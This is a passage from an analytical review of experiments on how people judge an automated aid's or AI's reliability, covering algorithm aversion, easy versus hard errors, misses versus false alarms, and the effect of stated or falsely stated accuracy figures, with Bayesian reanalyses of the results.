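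The researchers explained both results by the perfect-automation schema, the expectation that a machine is nearly always right. This expectation makes a machine look better than a person at first. It also makes the machine's errors more surprising and easier to remember than a person's, because people expect other people to make occasional mistakes.

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) used the soldier task again in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*. Students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted.

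A high expectation can't by itself explain why people would think less of a machine than of a person with the same record. Suppose one user starts at 95% and another at 70%, each with a prior worth 10 cases, and both see 16 right answers and 4 errors. Under the Beta-binomial model, the first user should finish at 85% and the second at 77%. The first user is disappointed but still rates the aid higher than the second does. If surprise leads the first user to count every error twice, their estimate drops to 75%, just below the second user's.

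So the schema explanation needs a further assumption, such as that people remember surprising errors better, or that they believe machines either work or are broken. Someone who believes the latter could reasonably lower their estimate from 99% to 77% after a single error, as in the earlier example of an aid that may have changed.

In Kelly and colleagues' trivia experiment, workers initially estimated that the AI was more accurate than a person who was in fact equally accurate. Feedback narrowed this gap but didn't reverse it. This suggests that the reversal Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues saw in people's decisions may not extend to what people believe about accuracy.

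### Rejecting a better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. In the first of the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion*, the task was to use details from business students' applications to predict how well they would do on their course, and a statistical model made predictions from the same details. The 361 participants were in four groups. One group saw the model's predictions and the true results for 15 students, another made its own predictions and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Participants then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus in the next round.

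About two thirds of the people who hadn't seen the model perform chose it, compared with about a quarter of those who had. Even people who had seen the model outperform them were less willing to choose it. The aversion also appeared when the choice was between the model and someone else's predictions, so wanting to rely on oneself doesn't fully explain it.

These results are good evidence that seeing a model perform can make people less willing to use it, but weaker evidence about how people estimate reliability. Nobody can predict a student's performance exactly, so nearly all of the model's predictions were off by some amount, and there is no natural way to define the share that were "right". People who had expected the model to be almost exact were correct to lose some confidence in it when they saw that it wasn't. But they misjudged how it compared with them, since their own predictions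 were worse.

Dietvorst and colleagues also report that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. People may give the algorithm's mistake too much weight or the person's too little. The faster loss of confidence could also be partly justified if they had started with a higher opinion of the algorithm, because the same error should lower a high estimate more than a low one.

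### Mistakes that look easy

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested whether it matters which cases an aid gets wrong in *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*. In the first of two studies, people searched for targets with an aid that missed either easy-to-see or hard-to-see targets. Those whose aid missed easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, where its help would have been useful. They also performed worse overall. Müller (2025) cites this work in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* for the claim that people underestimate a detector's reliability when it fails on images that seem easy.

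In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2022), 225 participants each read 30 sentences from shoppers' descriptions of a product, and each sentence had the label "jacket" or "laptop". Some sentences were easy to classify, such as one asking for lots of pockets and a hood. Others were difficult, and some were practically impossible, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one". Participants said whether each label was correct, but they never found out whether they were right. At the end, they estimated how many labels had been correct.

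Three groups saw labels that were right 73% of the time, with 8 errors in 30. The errors were all on easy sentences for one group, all on difficult ones for another, and all on impossible ones for the third. Two more groups saw no errors.

| Errors | True accuracy | Share of labels participants accepted | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, on easy sentences | 73% | 64% | 66% |
| 8, on difficult sentences | 73% | 79% | 73% |
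| 8, on impossible sentences | 73% | 86% | 78% |
| None, mixed sentences | 100% | 89% | 82% |
| None, all sentences easy | 100% | 99% | 95% |

The estimates differ by 12 points between the first row and the third, although the true accuracy is the same. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people remember obvious mistakes more easily and so give them more weight. But the third column supports a simpler explanation, that people noticed the easy errors and overlooked many of the others. In the third group's set, only two of the ten impossible sentences had correct labels, but participants accepted 67% of the ten labels. Some said they had agreed whenever they were in doubt.

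The first group caught nearly all eight errors and also rejected about three correct labels. By their own judgments, the labels were right only 64% of the time, and they estimated 66%. This estimate was 7 points below the true figure, but they gave no extra weight to the errors they believed they had seen. If obvious errors were especially prominent in memory, this group should have estimated less than 64%.

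The people who gave estimates well below the share of labels they had accepted were in the other groups. They may have remembered doubts about labels they had accepted. Two attention checks, which instructed everyone to answer "no", may also have made the record seem worse than it was. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest this may be why people thought a perfect set of easy labels contained 1.5 errors on average.

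Participants also didn't know whether a machine or a person had produced the labels, so the difference between easy and impossible errors can't depend on high expectations of machines.

Anthis and colleagues ran an experiment in which nobody could overlook an error. As described earlier, participants saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it. The researchers put the tool's failures either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones, and showed participants a summary of the results before they bid. They registered their predictions in advance:

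| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| More errors reduce bids | Held |
| Errors on easy diagrams reduce bids more than errors on hard ones | Did not hold |
| The difference between easy and hard errors is larger when there are several errors | Did not hold |
| Three easy errors reduce bids at least as much as five hard ones | Held, with an allowance of 5 cents |
| One easy error reduces bids at least as much as three hard ones | Did not hold, with the same allowance |

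The average bid was 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fourth prediction is weak support for the idea that easy errors are worse. Going from three errors to five lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents overall, so the prediction would probably have held even if difficulty made no difference.

People's answers to a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be did depend on the difficulty of the errors they had seen, but the effect was small (p = 0.036 one-sided, or about 0.07 two-sided). An exploratory analysis also found that among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors bid less than those who had seen five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that such people have weaker expectations about what AI can do, but this was one of several subgroups they examined.

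The contrast with the sentence study suggests that easy errors lower estimates largely because people notice them. The comparison isn't clean, because participants gave estimates in one study and bids in the other.

In each of the three experiments in Müller's train study, 33 people watched short image sequences of people near railway tracks, in which red highlights marked everyone a simulated AI had detected. They then rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, average ratings were 95 when the AI detected everyone, 66 when it missed people who were relatively hard to see, and 54 when it missed people in plain sight. The original images appeared next to the highlighted ones, so participants had a good chance of spotting either kind of miss, but they still rated the obvious ones as worse.

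But participants were also rating something other than detection. Müller told them that the AI couldn't judge danger, yet their average rating was 36 when it missed a partly hidden or oddly positioned person on the tracks close to the train, and 82 when it missed a similarly hard-to-see person far away and off the tracks. That difference is much larger than the one between obvious and less obvious misses. A rating of 54 therefore doesn't mean that people thought the AI detected 54% of the people present.

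### What an easy mistake implies about other cases

People can have a good reason, beyond noticing the error, to think less of an aid that gets an easy case wrong. Most people find that someone who gets simple questions wrong will do even worse on hard ones. If they assume the same about a machine, an easy error is also evidence about cases they haven't seen.

Suppose half of all emails are easy for a person to classify and half are hard. A user thinks a new filter is equally likely to be good or poor. A good filter classifies 99% of easy emails and 81% of hard ones correctly, for an overall reliability of 90%. A poor one classifies 80% of easy emails and 40% of hard ones correctly, for an overall reliability of 60%. Before seeing any results, the user should estimate the filter's reliability at 75%. A good filter misclassifies 1% of easy emails and a poor one 20%, so after one error on an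 easy email, the filter is 20 times as likely to be poor as good, and the user's estimate should fall to 61%.

The last column of the table gives the estimates if how hard an email is for people has no effect on the filter's accuracy. In that case, a good filter classifies 90% of both kinds of email correctly, and a poor one 60%.

| What the user sees first | Estimate if the filter finds the same emails hard | Estimate if human difficulty is irrelevant |
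|---|---|---|
| Error on an easy email | 61% | 66% |
| Error on a hard email | 67% | 66% |
| Right answer on an easy email | 77% | 78% |
| Right answer on a hard email | 80% | 78% |

Users who wrongly assume that the emails they find hard are also hard for the filter will underestimate it after it gets an easy email wrong and overestimate it after it gets a hard one right. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this assumption "projection" and report that it distorted people's beliefs about AI in laboratory experiments. People treated failures on tasks that humans find easy, and successes on tasks that humans find difficult, as highly informative about an AI's overall performance. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, potential users thought less of the AI when its unhelpful answers were further from what a person would have said, even though those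 answers were no less useful than the alternatives.

The assumption is reasonable when the same thing makes a case hard for both the person and the aid. An email may not contain enough information for anybody to classify it, and Müller notes that detectors, like people, have trouble with poor light, motion blur and small, distant objects. *Transparent systems, opaque results* uses a simulated aid designed to make more errors on harder trials, because the researchers think this is highly plausible for real automation, so participants who make the assumption in that experiment are correct by design.

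The assumption fails when a machine's abilities have a different cause from a person's. Anthis and colleagues give the example of AI systems that speak dozens of languages but can miscount the letters in a common word. A miscounted letter is poor evidence of how well such a system translates. Similarly, a phishing filter might misread a sender's name that any reader would recognise and still be very good at tracing links to fraudulent sites.

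When a user knows an aid's full record, even a correct assumption about what easy errors imply has no bearing on how many errors the aid made. If it was right on 22 of 30 emails, that count is the same whether the errors were easy or hard, although the kind of error may justify different predictions if the next emails are harder or easier than those 30. But Papenmeier and colleagues' participants didn't know the full record, because nobody told them which labels were correct. Someone who saw eight glaring errors on easy sentences had some reason to suspect more among the sentences they couldn't judge.

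### Misses and false alarms

Researchers have often found that false alarms damage trust more than misses do, perhaps because people notice an alarm more readily than the absence of one. Others have found the reverse. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson found that the two kinds of error had similar effects when both were easy to recognise.

In Müller's second experiment, an AI that missed people got an average rating of 65, and one that highlighted an object as if it were a person got 79. Much of the difference came from how dangerous the errors were. When Müller compared only people and objects outside the train's path, participants rated misses lower than false alarms only close to the train. In the third experiment, adding false alarms to sequences that already contained misses lowered the average from 71.5 to 65. False alarms alone had lowered it by about 16 points in the second experiment.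 This comparison is between different groups of people, but it suggests that a second kind of error lowers the rating less than the first.

To compare misses and false alarms fairly, an experimenter has to give them the same consequences. Sanchez (2006) did this in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid*, using a simulated farm vehicle and an aid that warned of deer ahead. Participants steered around a deer by pressing a key, and could check for deer themselves by holding down the spacebar. Missing a deer caused a collision, and so did steering in response to a false alarm. Either collision lost the participant an acre of crops.

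The main experiment had 60 younger and 60 older adults without farming experience. Sanchez divided the one-hour session into 240 slots of 15 seconds. The aid was wrong in 11 of them, so its reliability was 95.4%. Half the participants had ten false alarms and one miss, and the other half had ten misses and one false alarm.

Participants' estimates of reliability depended on their age and on when the errors happened, but Sanchez reports no effect of error type on these estimates. Error type did affect what participants checked. When the errors came throughout the hour, most of the younger adults whose aid missed deer kept looking for deer while it was silent, and about 65% did so in a typical slot in the second half. Most of those whose aid gave false alarms had stopped doing this by then, but they kept checking its alarms.

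This pattern makes sense given how often each answer was right. When the aid was prone to false alarms, its alarms were right 83% of the time and its silences 99%. When it was prone to misses, its alarms were right 98% of the time and its silences 95%. People seem to have learned which answer to check, even though their overall estimates didn't show it. From those estimates alone, the type of error would have seemed not to matter.

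### Early and late errors

Sanchez also varied when the errors happened. They came throughout the hour for a third of the participants, only in the first half for another third, and only in the second half for the rest. Under the Beta-binomial model, the final estimate should be the same in each case. Older adults' final estimates were lower when the errors came late. Timing made no significant difference to younger adults' estimates, although late errors lowered their trust ratings. Only 20 people in each age group had each timing, so a moderate effect on younger adults' estimates could have gone undetected. *Understanding reliance on automation* (Sanchez, Rogers, Fisk and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment on a simulated harvester with the same numbers of younger and older adults as Sanchez's.

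Sanchez interprets the result as a recency effect, but also suggests that people whose aid had been perfect for half an hour may have come to expect perfection and been disappointed. A third possibility is that people thought the aid had changed. In the second half of the session, the aid was about 91% reliable for people whose errors came late and perfect for people whose errors came early. If participants were judging the aid's current reliability, the two groups were right to give different answers.

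Younger adults didn't change their checking any sooner when all the errors came in the first half hour. Those who saw false alarms early also kept checking alarms throughout the second half hour, when the aid made no errors. Clustered errors can therefore affect what people do long after the cluster ends, even when they have no clear effect on the reliability people report.

In *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, the timing of a failure did not affect how much trust fell. Trust dropped immediately and then recovered fully, but more slowly. Equal weighting of failures and successes predicts this kind of asymmetry for a highly rated system.

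### Whether people give errors too much weight

If an aid's reliability is constant, a Bayesian estimate of it lies between the reliability the person expected and the success rate they saw. Someone who expected 70% and saw 80% could reasonably estimate 72% or 79%, depending on how firmly they held their expectation, but not 65%. Researchers can therefore test whether someone overweights errors by checking whether their estimate is below both numbers, without measuring how firm the expectation was. The test has to use the success rate the person believes they saw, because they can't give weight to an error they didn't notice.

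None of the experiments in this section can show that people think a machine is wrong more often than its record warrants. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues' main finding and the algorithm-aversion studies are about choices, and Anthis and colleagues measured bids. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues found that trust fell after errors, as did the driving study, while Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson found lower trust and less agreement after errors on easy tasks than after errors on difficult ones. These results can show that people treat a machine unfairly compared with a person, or that they reject help that would have been worth having.

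Papenmeier and colleagues' easy-error group gave an estimate below the true record, but not below the record as they saw it. Sanchez found that most participants underestimated the 95.4% reliable aid. A cautious prior wouldn't explain much of that, because someone who started at 70% with a prior worth 10 cases would reach 94% after 240 15-second slots. But participants had no particular reason to count 15 seconds of correct silence as a success. On the 61 occasions when there was a deer or an alarm, the aid was right 82% of the time. The size of the underestimate therefore depends on how the experimenter divides up the silence, and a long quiet drive could make almost any alarm look 99% reliable.

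Dreyfuss and Raux come closer to showing a mistaken belief, because people drew conclusions about overall performance that the AI's failures didn't support. But the mistake is about which errors are informative, and people also raise their estimates too much after a success on a hard task. The finding therefore doesn't show that people overweight errors in general.

In the ground-robot experiment, one group estimated the reliability of a 75% reliable aid at 64%. This is one of the few estimates that might show people overweighting errors, since the other groups' answers implied a higher starting expectation. But the group was small, and nobody asked its members what they had expected. Barron and Yechiam's gambling experiment is better evidence of overweighting, because people overestimated the probability of a rare loss by more than a plausible prior expectation would explain, but it didn't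 involve an aid.

In Müller's study, the participants' own earlier ratings provide a different kind of benchmark. Participants rated the AI on each of the ten images in a sequence and then on the sequence as a whole. The overall rating matched the average of the ten when the AI made no mistakes, but was 8 points lower than the average when the AI missed people who were hard to see and 15 points lower when it missed people in plain sight. Participants had just rated the same images, so neither their prior expectations nor unnoticed errors can easily explain the gap. They gave more weight to the images on which the AI did badly when they rated the whole sequence. They may have been right to do so, because the question was how well the AI had done its job, and missing just one person can cause a train accident.

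There is fairly good evidence that errors disproportionately affect people's overall ratings of an aid and their willingness to use it, particularly when they can compare it with a person. It is plausible but unproven that errors also push estimates of reliability below what the evidence warrants. To test this, researchers would need to ask people to estimate the aid's reliability before the first case and, after the last case, to say how many errors they noticed.

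## Experiments that state the aid's accuracy, truly or falsely

Most participants in the experiments described so far had to work out for themselves how often their aid was right. An aid's maker can try to save users this work by publishing an accuracy figure. Researchers test whether this succeeds by giving the figure to some participants and withholding it from others. Some researchers also state a false figure, to separate the effect of the statement from the effect of the aid's actual record.

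### A phishing filter with and without a stated figure

In 2018, Chen and colleagues published two experiments in which people looked for phishing emails with the help of a detection system. The researchers varied how reliable the system was, whether participants read a description of its reliability, and whether participants got outcome feedback. Some emails were easy to classify and others were difficult. An early outline of the project, *Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context*, lists as measures a rating of how much people trusted the warnings, whether they complied with them, and how good their decisions were.

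Feedback made people's ratings and behaviour match the system's reliability more closely. A description raised only the ratings. The system's actual reliability had a large effect on performance, though the benefit of a more reliable system may have depended on how difficult the emails were.

So if a company publishes its filter's accuracy, users may say they trust the filter more but treat its labels much as before. Feedback gives people evidence about the filter, but it also teaches them what phishing emails look like and how often they themselves are wrong. Someone who has just misjudged five emails out of ten has a new reason to accept the filter's labels. Better estimates of the filter's reliability may therefore explain only part of the advantage of feedback.

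In a follow-up experiment, 510 people each classified 20 emails online. The filter was right 60% or 90% of the time, and its errors were either all false alarms or all misses. Feedback and a more reliable filter both made people more accurate, but stating the filter's exact accuracy did not by itself. It may have helped in combination with another factor, because the researchers also list it among the things that improved performance. People agreed less with the filter that raised false alarms than with the one that missed phishing. With the 60% filter, misses led people to agree too often, and feedback reduced this excess agreement.

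These agreement rates are hard to interpret because people can agree with one filter more than another without using the labels. Suppose 10 of the 20 emails were phishing. A filter with 60% accuracy would label 18 emails legitimate if all its errors were misses, but would label 18 phishing if all its errors were false alarms. People tend to call emails legitimate, so if they sorted them as well as the unaided participants in *NEST-Phish*, they would agree with the first filter on 62% of emails and with the second on 51% without looking at either filter's labels. Trust ratings followed a similar pattern to agreement, though, so this probably doesn't fully explain the agreement rates.

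### Trusting an aid because it has a figure

Stating an aid's accuracy could raise trust without improving calibration if people trust the aid more after seeing any figure, high or low. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found something close to this. People tried to detect deception with a model's help, and they trusted the model more when told its accuracy was 50%, no better than a coin toss, than when told nothing about its accuracy. Higher figures generally raised trust further.

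Explaining the percentage as a frequency (for example, five right answers in ten) removed nearly all of the 50% figure's effect. People may take a bare percentage as a sign that somebody has tested the model, and think about the number itself only when the wording prompts them to.

The effect may not hold generally. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), another study of spotting deceptive text, found that guidelines and a statement of the model's accuracy did not significantly raise trust.

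### One screen of results against a stated figure

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested what happens when an aid's stated accuracy differs from its record. Participants read about real speed dates and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

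In the first experiment, 1,994 people each made predictions about 40 speed dates. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of "a large data set of speed dating participants" and saw the figure again with each prediction. These statements were true because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies. They chose 40 dates on which all four models gave the same answers. After 20 predictions, participants saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% for everyone.

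Before that screen, people followed the model more when the stated figure was 90% or 95%. Figures of 60% and 70% made little difference compared with no figure, so unlike in the deception study, a low figure did not raise trust. Paying half the participants 10 cents for each correct answer had no detectable effect.

The screen greatly weakened the statement's influence:

| Measure | Variation explained by the stated figure, first 20 predictions | Last 20 predictions |
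|---|---|---|
| Switching to the model's answer after disagreeing | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Agreeing with the model | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Trust rating | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The share of variation explained depends on the square of the differences between groups, so the differences shrank less than the shares in the table did. If people within each group varied as much after the screen as before, the differences fell to between 40% and 47% of their original size.

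This gives a rough estimate of how much weight people gave the stated figure. Suppose their initial beliefs, including whatever they took from the figure, counted as much as n observed cases. Under the Beta-binomial model, 20 new cases should reduce the figure's influence to n/(n + 20) of its original level. A drop to between 40% and 47% implies that n was between about 13 and 18. The researchers had tested the models on 500 people, and for someone who counted all 500 as evidence about the new dates, the figure would have kept 96% of its influence. People treated the figure as if it came from a much smaller test, or one that was only loosely relevant. The calculation assumes that their behaviour changed in proportion to their estimates, which nobody measured, but 18 is so far below 500 that the conclusion probably doesn't depend on this assumption.

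The screen also gave participants a stated figure, and they never found out which individual predictions were right. The experiment therefore shows that a summary of 20 of the user's own cases can outweigh a summary of many more cases from elsewhere, but not how quickly case-by-case experience would displace a statement.

In a second experiment with 757 people, Yin and colleagues stated a model's accuracy as either 60% or 90%, and the model got either 55% or 100% of its first 20 predictions right. After a perfect record, people given the 90% figure still followed the model more than those given the 60% figure. After the 55% record, the two groups did not detectably differ.

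This is odd, because in each case one group had overwhelming evidence against its stated figure. A 60% model would get all 20 right about once in 27,000 attempts, and a 90% model would get 11 or fewer right about once in 17,000. The low figure seems to have still mattered after people saw a perfect record, but the high figure did not matter after they saw a poor one. This asymmetry is uncertain, because in a third experiment, with 1,042 people and stated figures of 50% and 90%, the stated figure still mattered after a 55% record. Yin and colleagues attribute the different result to the wider gap between the two stated figures.

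They also explored why people changed how often they followed the model. The data best fitted the explanation that people compared the model's observed accuracy with their own and trusted it more if it had done better than they had. This did not hold when the model had done much worse than its stated figure. An exaggerated claim may therefore lead people to trust an aid less than they would have based on its record alone.

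Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, used the same task, added a confidence score to each of the model's predictions, and asked people how likely each prediction was to be right. Stated and observed accuracy affected both these estimates and whether people followed the model. The confidence score had a larger effect on the estimates but no reliable effect on whether people followed the model. A figure can therefore change how likely people think an aid is to be right without changing whether they follow it.

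People gave a lot of weight to a few observed cases, which Rechkemmer and Yin describe as potentially irrational. But a record far from the stated figure is a reason to doubt that the figure applies, as with the filter that got only 14 of 20 emails right.

### False labels for a detector of fake faces

Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, gave some participants a false figure for an AI's accuracy. Participants judged whether pictures of faces were photographs or computer-generated. They judged 18 images alone, then another 18 with the AI's verdict shown above each one. Some groups also saw a sentence beside the verdict saying that the AI was 60% or 90% accurate, and for half of these groups the researchers had swapped the two figures. Each group had 50 people, and the procedure did not include feedback on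 which answers were right.

| AI's true accuracy | Stated accuracy | Agreement with the AI | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 56% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 56% | 60% |
| 60% | 90% (false) | 60% | 61% |
| 90% | None | 63% | 63% |
| 90% | 60% (false) | 62% | 62% |
| 90% | 90% | 65% | 65% |

With either AI, agreement was 3 or 4 points higher when the stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 60%. Either difference could be due to chance, and even together they are only suggestive. As in the speed-dating experiment, stating a figure of 60% had about the same effect as stating no figure.

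The AI's true accuracy made a bigger difference to how often people agreed with it, 6 or 7 points. Boyd and colleagues conclude that people can recognise how well an AI is performing without being told. They may be right, but the agreement rates are weak evidence for this, because more than half of the difference could appear even if people ignored the AI. People working alone were right about 56% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would agree by chance with the AI that was 60% accurate on 51% of images, and with the one that was 90% accurate on 55%.

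By the same calculation, people seem to have made little use of an accurate figure. When the 90% AI had the true label, agreement was about 10 points higher than expected by chance, when it could have been up to 45 points higher. People seem to have adopted the AI's answer in fewer than a quarter of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. Adopting it every time would have raised their accuracy from 65% to 90%.

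### When the figure is a surprise

Stating an aid's accuracy had a clearer effect when the aid was much worse than people expected. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, used transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and only one is honest. Participants read five transcripts and guessed who was honest in each. They then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The AI's guesses came from the language model GPT-4, and the researchers selected transcripts so that it was right about one, two or three of the five.

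| AI's accuracy | Effect on participants' accuracy when it was undisclosed | Effect when it was disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Significant fall | No fall |
| 40% | Slight fall, not significant | No improvement |
| 60% | Significant improvement | Significant improvement |

Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked people how well they expected the AI to do. The researchers attribute all of the overreliance on the two weaker AIs to expectations that were too high. The 60% AI met people's expectations, so disclosing its accuracy did not change how much they used it.

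Participants who knew that the AI was right only 20% of the time could have beaten chance by choosing a contestant it didn't pick. Each of the other two contestants had a 40% chance of being the honest one, compared with a third for a random guess. Participants working alone on those five transcripts did worse than chance. People who learned that the AI was bad stopped following it but apparently didn't use it in reverse, much like Li and Steyvers's participants with the AI whose confidence was reversed.

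*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (DGP stands for "data-generating process") tested a figure much closer to what people already thought. Its 377 participants each judged 160 faces without ever learning anyone's true age. For each face, they gave the probability that the person was over 21, saw the AI's advice ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21"), and could then revise their answer.

Half of the participants read at the start that the AI was right about 76% of the time and better than most people. At the end, they estimated its accuracy at 68% on average, compared with 67% among those who had not read this. The information still brought individual estimates closer to the truth. They were off by an average of 14 points with it and 18 points without it.

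The same half also saw the AI's accuracy for each kind of advice in a pop-up message in every round. Yet, as described earlier, they put the accuracy of "Under 21" advice at 62% instead of 80%. How bad a mistake this was depends on what the message contained. The paper's main text says it gave the chance of correct advice for each kind of person, which was 83% for people over 21 and 70% for people under 21. Participants would then have needed Bayes' rule and the share of people over 21 to work out the 80%. But a screenshot in the appendix shows predictive values instead, stating that when the AI predicted "Under 21", the person was over 21 in 20% of cases. If participants saw that message, they only had to subtract 20 from 100 to get the right answer.

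The information also did not change how people used the advice. With or without it, they left 79% of their answers unchanged. Their final answers were on the correct side of 50% about 66% of the time, 10 percentage points below the AI's accuracy.

### Which figure to state

Du and colleagues compared different kinds of figure in their threat-detector experiment. Sixty students looked for threats in images from simulated drones while also steering a drifting circle back to a crosshair, and could see only one of the two tasks at a time. Checking the images therefore cost them time on the other task. For the detector's 50 trials, the three kinds of figure come to:

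| Kind of figure | Value for this detector |
|---|---|
| Overall reliability | Right in 90% of trials |
| Predictive values | Right in 78% of alerts and 97% of silences |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | Alerts to 93% of threats and stays silent in 89% of trials without one |

People who knew the predictive values or the overall reliability used the detector more appropriately and scored higher than those who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates. Du and colleagues had predicted that these rates would help least, because people have to combine them with the base rate to know how much to believe an alert.

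That may not be the whole reason. Someone who mistook the hit rate for the chance that an alert was right would overestimate that chance by 15 points, while someone who applied the overall figure to alerts would overestimate it by 12. The errors for silence are also similar, with underestimates of 8 and 7 points. So the overall figure is only slightly less misleading for this detector. It may have worked better because a single number is easier to remember and apply while doing two tasks at once. With a lower base rate, the overall figure could mislead people much more about alerts.

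Du and colleagues also review an earlier experiment in which Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues told half of their participants, after they had finished, how many errors an aid had made over 200 slides. These participants rated the aid more favourably than the others did, whether they thought it was a machine or a person. This suggests that people form too low an opinion of an aid over a long series of cases, and that telling them the number of errors can correct it. The result could also be another instance of people trusting an aid more because they were given a figure for it.

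In a study by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, an aid helped soldiers tell friend from foe. It was always right when it identified someone as friendly, but its other answer, "unknown", could mean a friend, an enemy or a neutral person. Telling participants the predictive value of "unknown" improved their trust and reliance. But when Fletcher, Bartlett and colleagues added rings to simulated sonar images to show how likely a target was, people's overall ability to distinguish targets from noise didn't seem to improve.

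Vague figures may also be less useful than precise ones. Bagheri and Jamieson described an automated monitor's hit rate as "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%", and found no evidence that this helped participants, compared with those in an earlier experiment who had no such information. *Providing different levels of accuracy about the reliability of automation* (2022), which used similar simultaneous tasks, reports that people performed better when they got specific percentages. Bagheri and Jamieson's participants got a hit rate in vague wording, so either the wording or the choice of a hit rate could explain the poor result with "slightly above 50%".

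### Comparison with choices between gambles

Chen and colleagues present their results as an extension of the description-experience gap from rare events to common ones. In their data, feedback changed behaviour and a description did not. This is a gap between description and experience, but it differs from the one known from gambles, which concerns the weight people give to rare outcomes.

A reliable aid rarely makes errors. In gambles, people give rare outcomes more weight after reading the odds than after experiencing the outcomes. If they treated an aid's errors the same way, they would use a reliable aid less after reading its accuracy figure than after watching it work. The phishing results are partly consistent with this, because better calibration means using a reliable filter more. But better calibration also means using an unreliable filter less, and the research on gambles has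 little bearing on a filter that is wrong 40% of the time.

The causes probably differ too. Much of the gap with gambles comes from small samples in which the rare outcome never appears. In the follow-up phishing experiment, reliability meant the percentage of correct recommendations, so people who got feedback on all 20 emails should have seen two errors from the 90% filter and eight from the 60% one. Unrepresentative samples therefore can't explain why feedback had more effect than a description.

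A person who reads about a gamble has complete information and no experience, while a person who reads about a filter still has to judge each email and see the filter disagree with them. With aids, the gap between stated figures and experience is mostly in how much each changes people's behaviour. These experiments don't show whether people who read a figure also give too much weight to rare errors.

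### Why people discount a stated figure

People might discount a figure because they don't believe it, doubt that it applies to their own cases, or believe it but don't use it.

Outright disbelief can't be the general explanation. Bhattacharya and colleagues' participants believed the disclosed figures enough to stop following a bad AI, and Yin and colleagues' participants followed the model more because of high stated figures, before they had seen any results. People may believe a low figure more readily than a high one, since a company has no obvious motive to claim that its product is bad. Researchers could test this by asking people for an estimate right after they read the figure. In the experiment with the 160 faces, participants gave their estimates only at the end, so the 8-point gap between the stated 76% and the average estimate of 68% could reflect disbelief, forgetting, or a long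 series of faces on which the AI had seemed wrong.

Doubt about the figure's relevance fits the speed-dating results well. It would explain why people gave some weight to a large test, but less than half as much weight after seeing 20 cases of their own. Mild disbelief in the figure would have the same effect, however. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling some people that the figure was measured on the very cases they are about to see. People who doubt its relevance should then give it much more weight, while people who think the researchers are lying should not. None of these experiments made that comparison.

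It is harder to tell whether people fail to use the figure or just have a low estimate of the advice's accuracy, but *Learning from an Unknown DGP* gives enough numbers to try. Suppose someone thinks there is a 55% chance that a person is over 21, and then sees the advice "Under 21". If that advice is right 80% of the time, half the people are over 21, and the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the participant's, the answer should fall by 32 points, to 23%. Participants who started between 50% and 60% lowered their answers by only 8 points on average. But across both groups, people believed that "Under 21" advice was right only about 60% of the time, and someone who believes that should lower the answer by just 10 points. The low estimate therefore explains most of the shortfall.

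That holds only for people who were unsure. Participants who were at least 90% sure that a person was over 21 lowered their answers from 98% to 78% on average after the AI advised "Under 21". By the same calculation, even the AI's true accuracy would justify lowering them only to 91%. These participants may have taken the contradiction as a sign that they had missed something in the picture.

People's confidence in their own ability may also affect how much they rely on an aid. He and Buijsman used familiar analogies to explain a system's stated accuracy to people making loan predictions. Analogies can make the figure easier to understand, but they didn't lead people to rely on the system appropriately, and the researchers suspect that people overestimated their own ability. In the experiment with the faces, people gave the AI's advice about 3 percentage points less weight for each extra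 10 points of confidence in their own first answers, and about 3 points more for each extra 10 points of accuracy they estimated the AI had. Someone who believes the stated figure may therefore still have no reason to follow the aid if they think they are more accurate.

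## Estimates formed when nobody says who was right

A user who has no stated accuracy figure, or doesn't believe the one they have, must judge an aid by watching it work. This is hard without outcome feedback, because the user sees only the aid's answers and their own. The obvious substitute for feedback is to count how often the two agree.

### How little agreement reveals

Suppose a person and an aid each choose between two answers. The person is right with probability p, the aid is right with probability q, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

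agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

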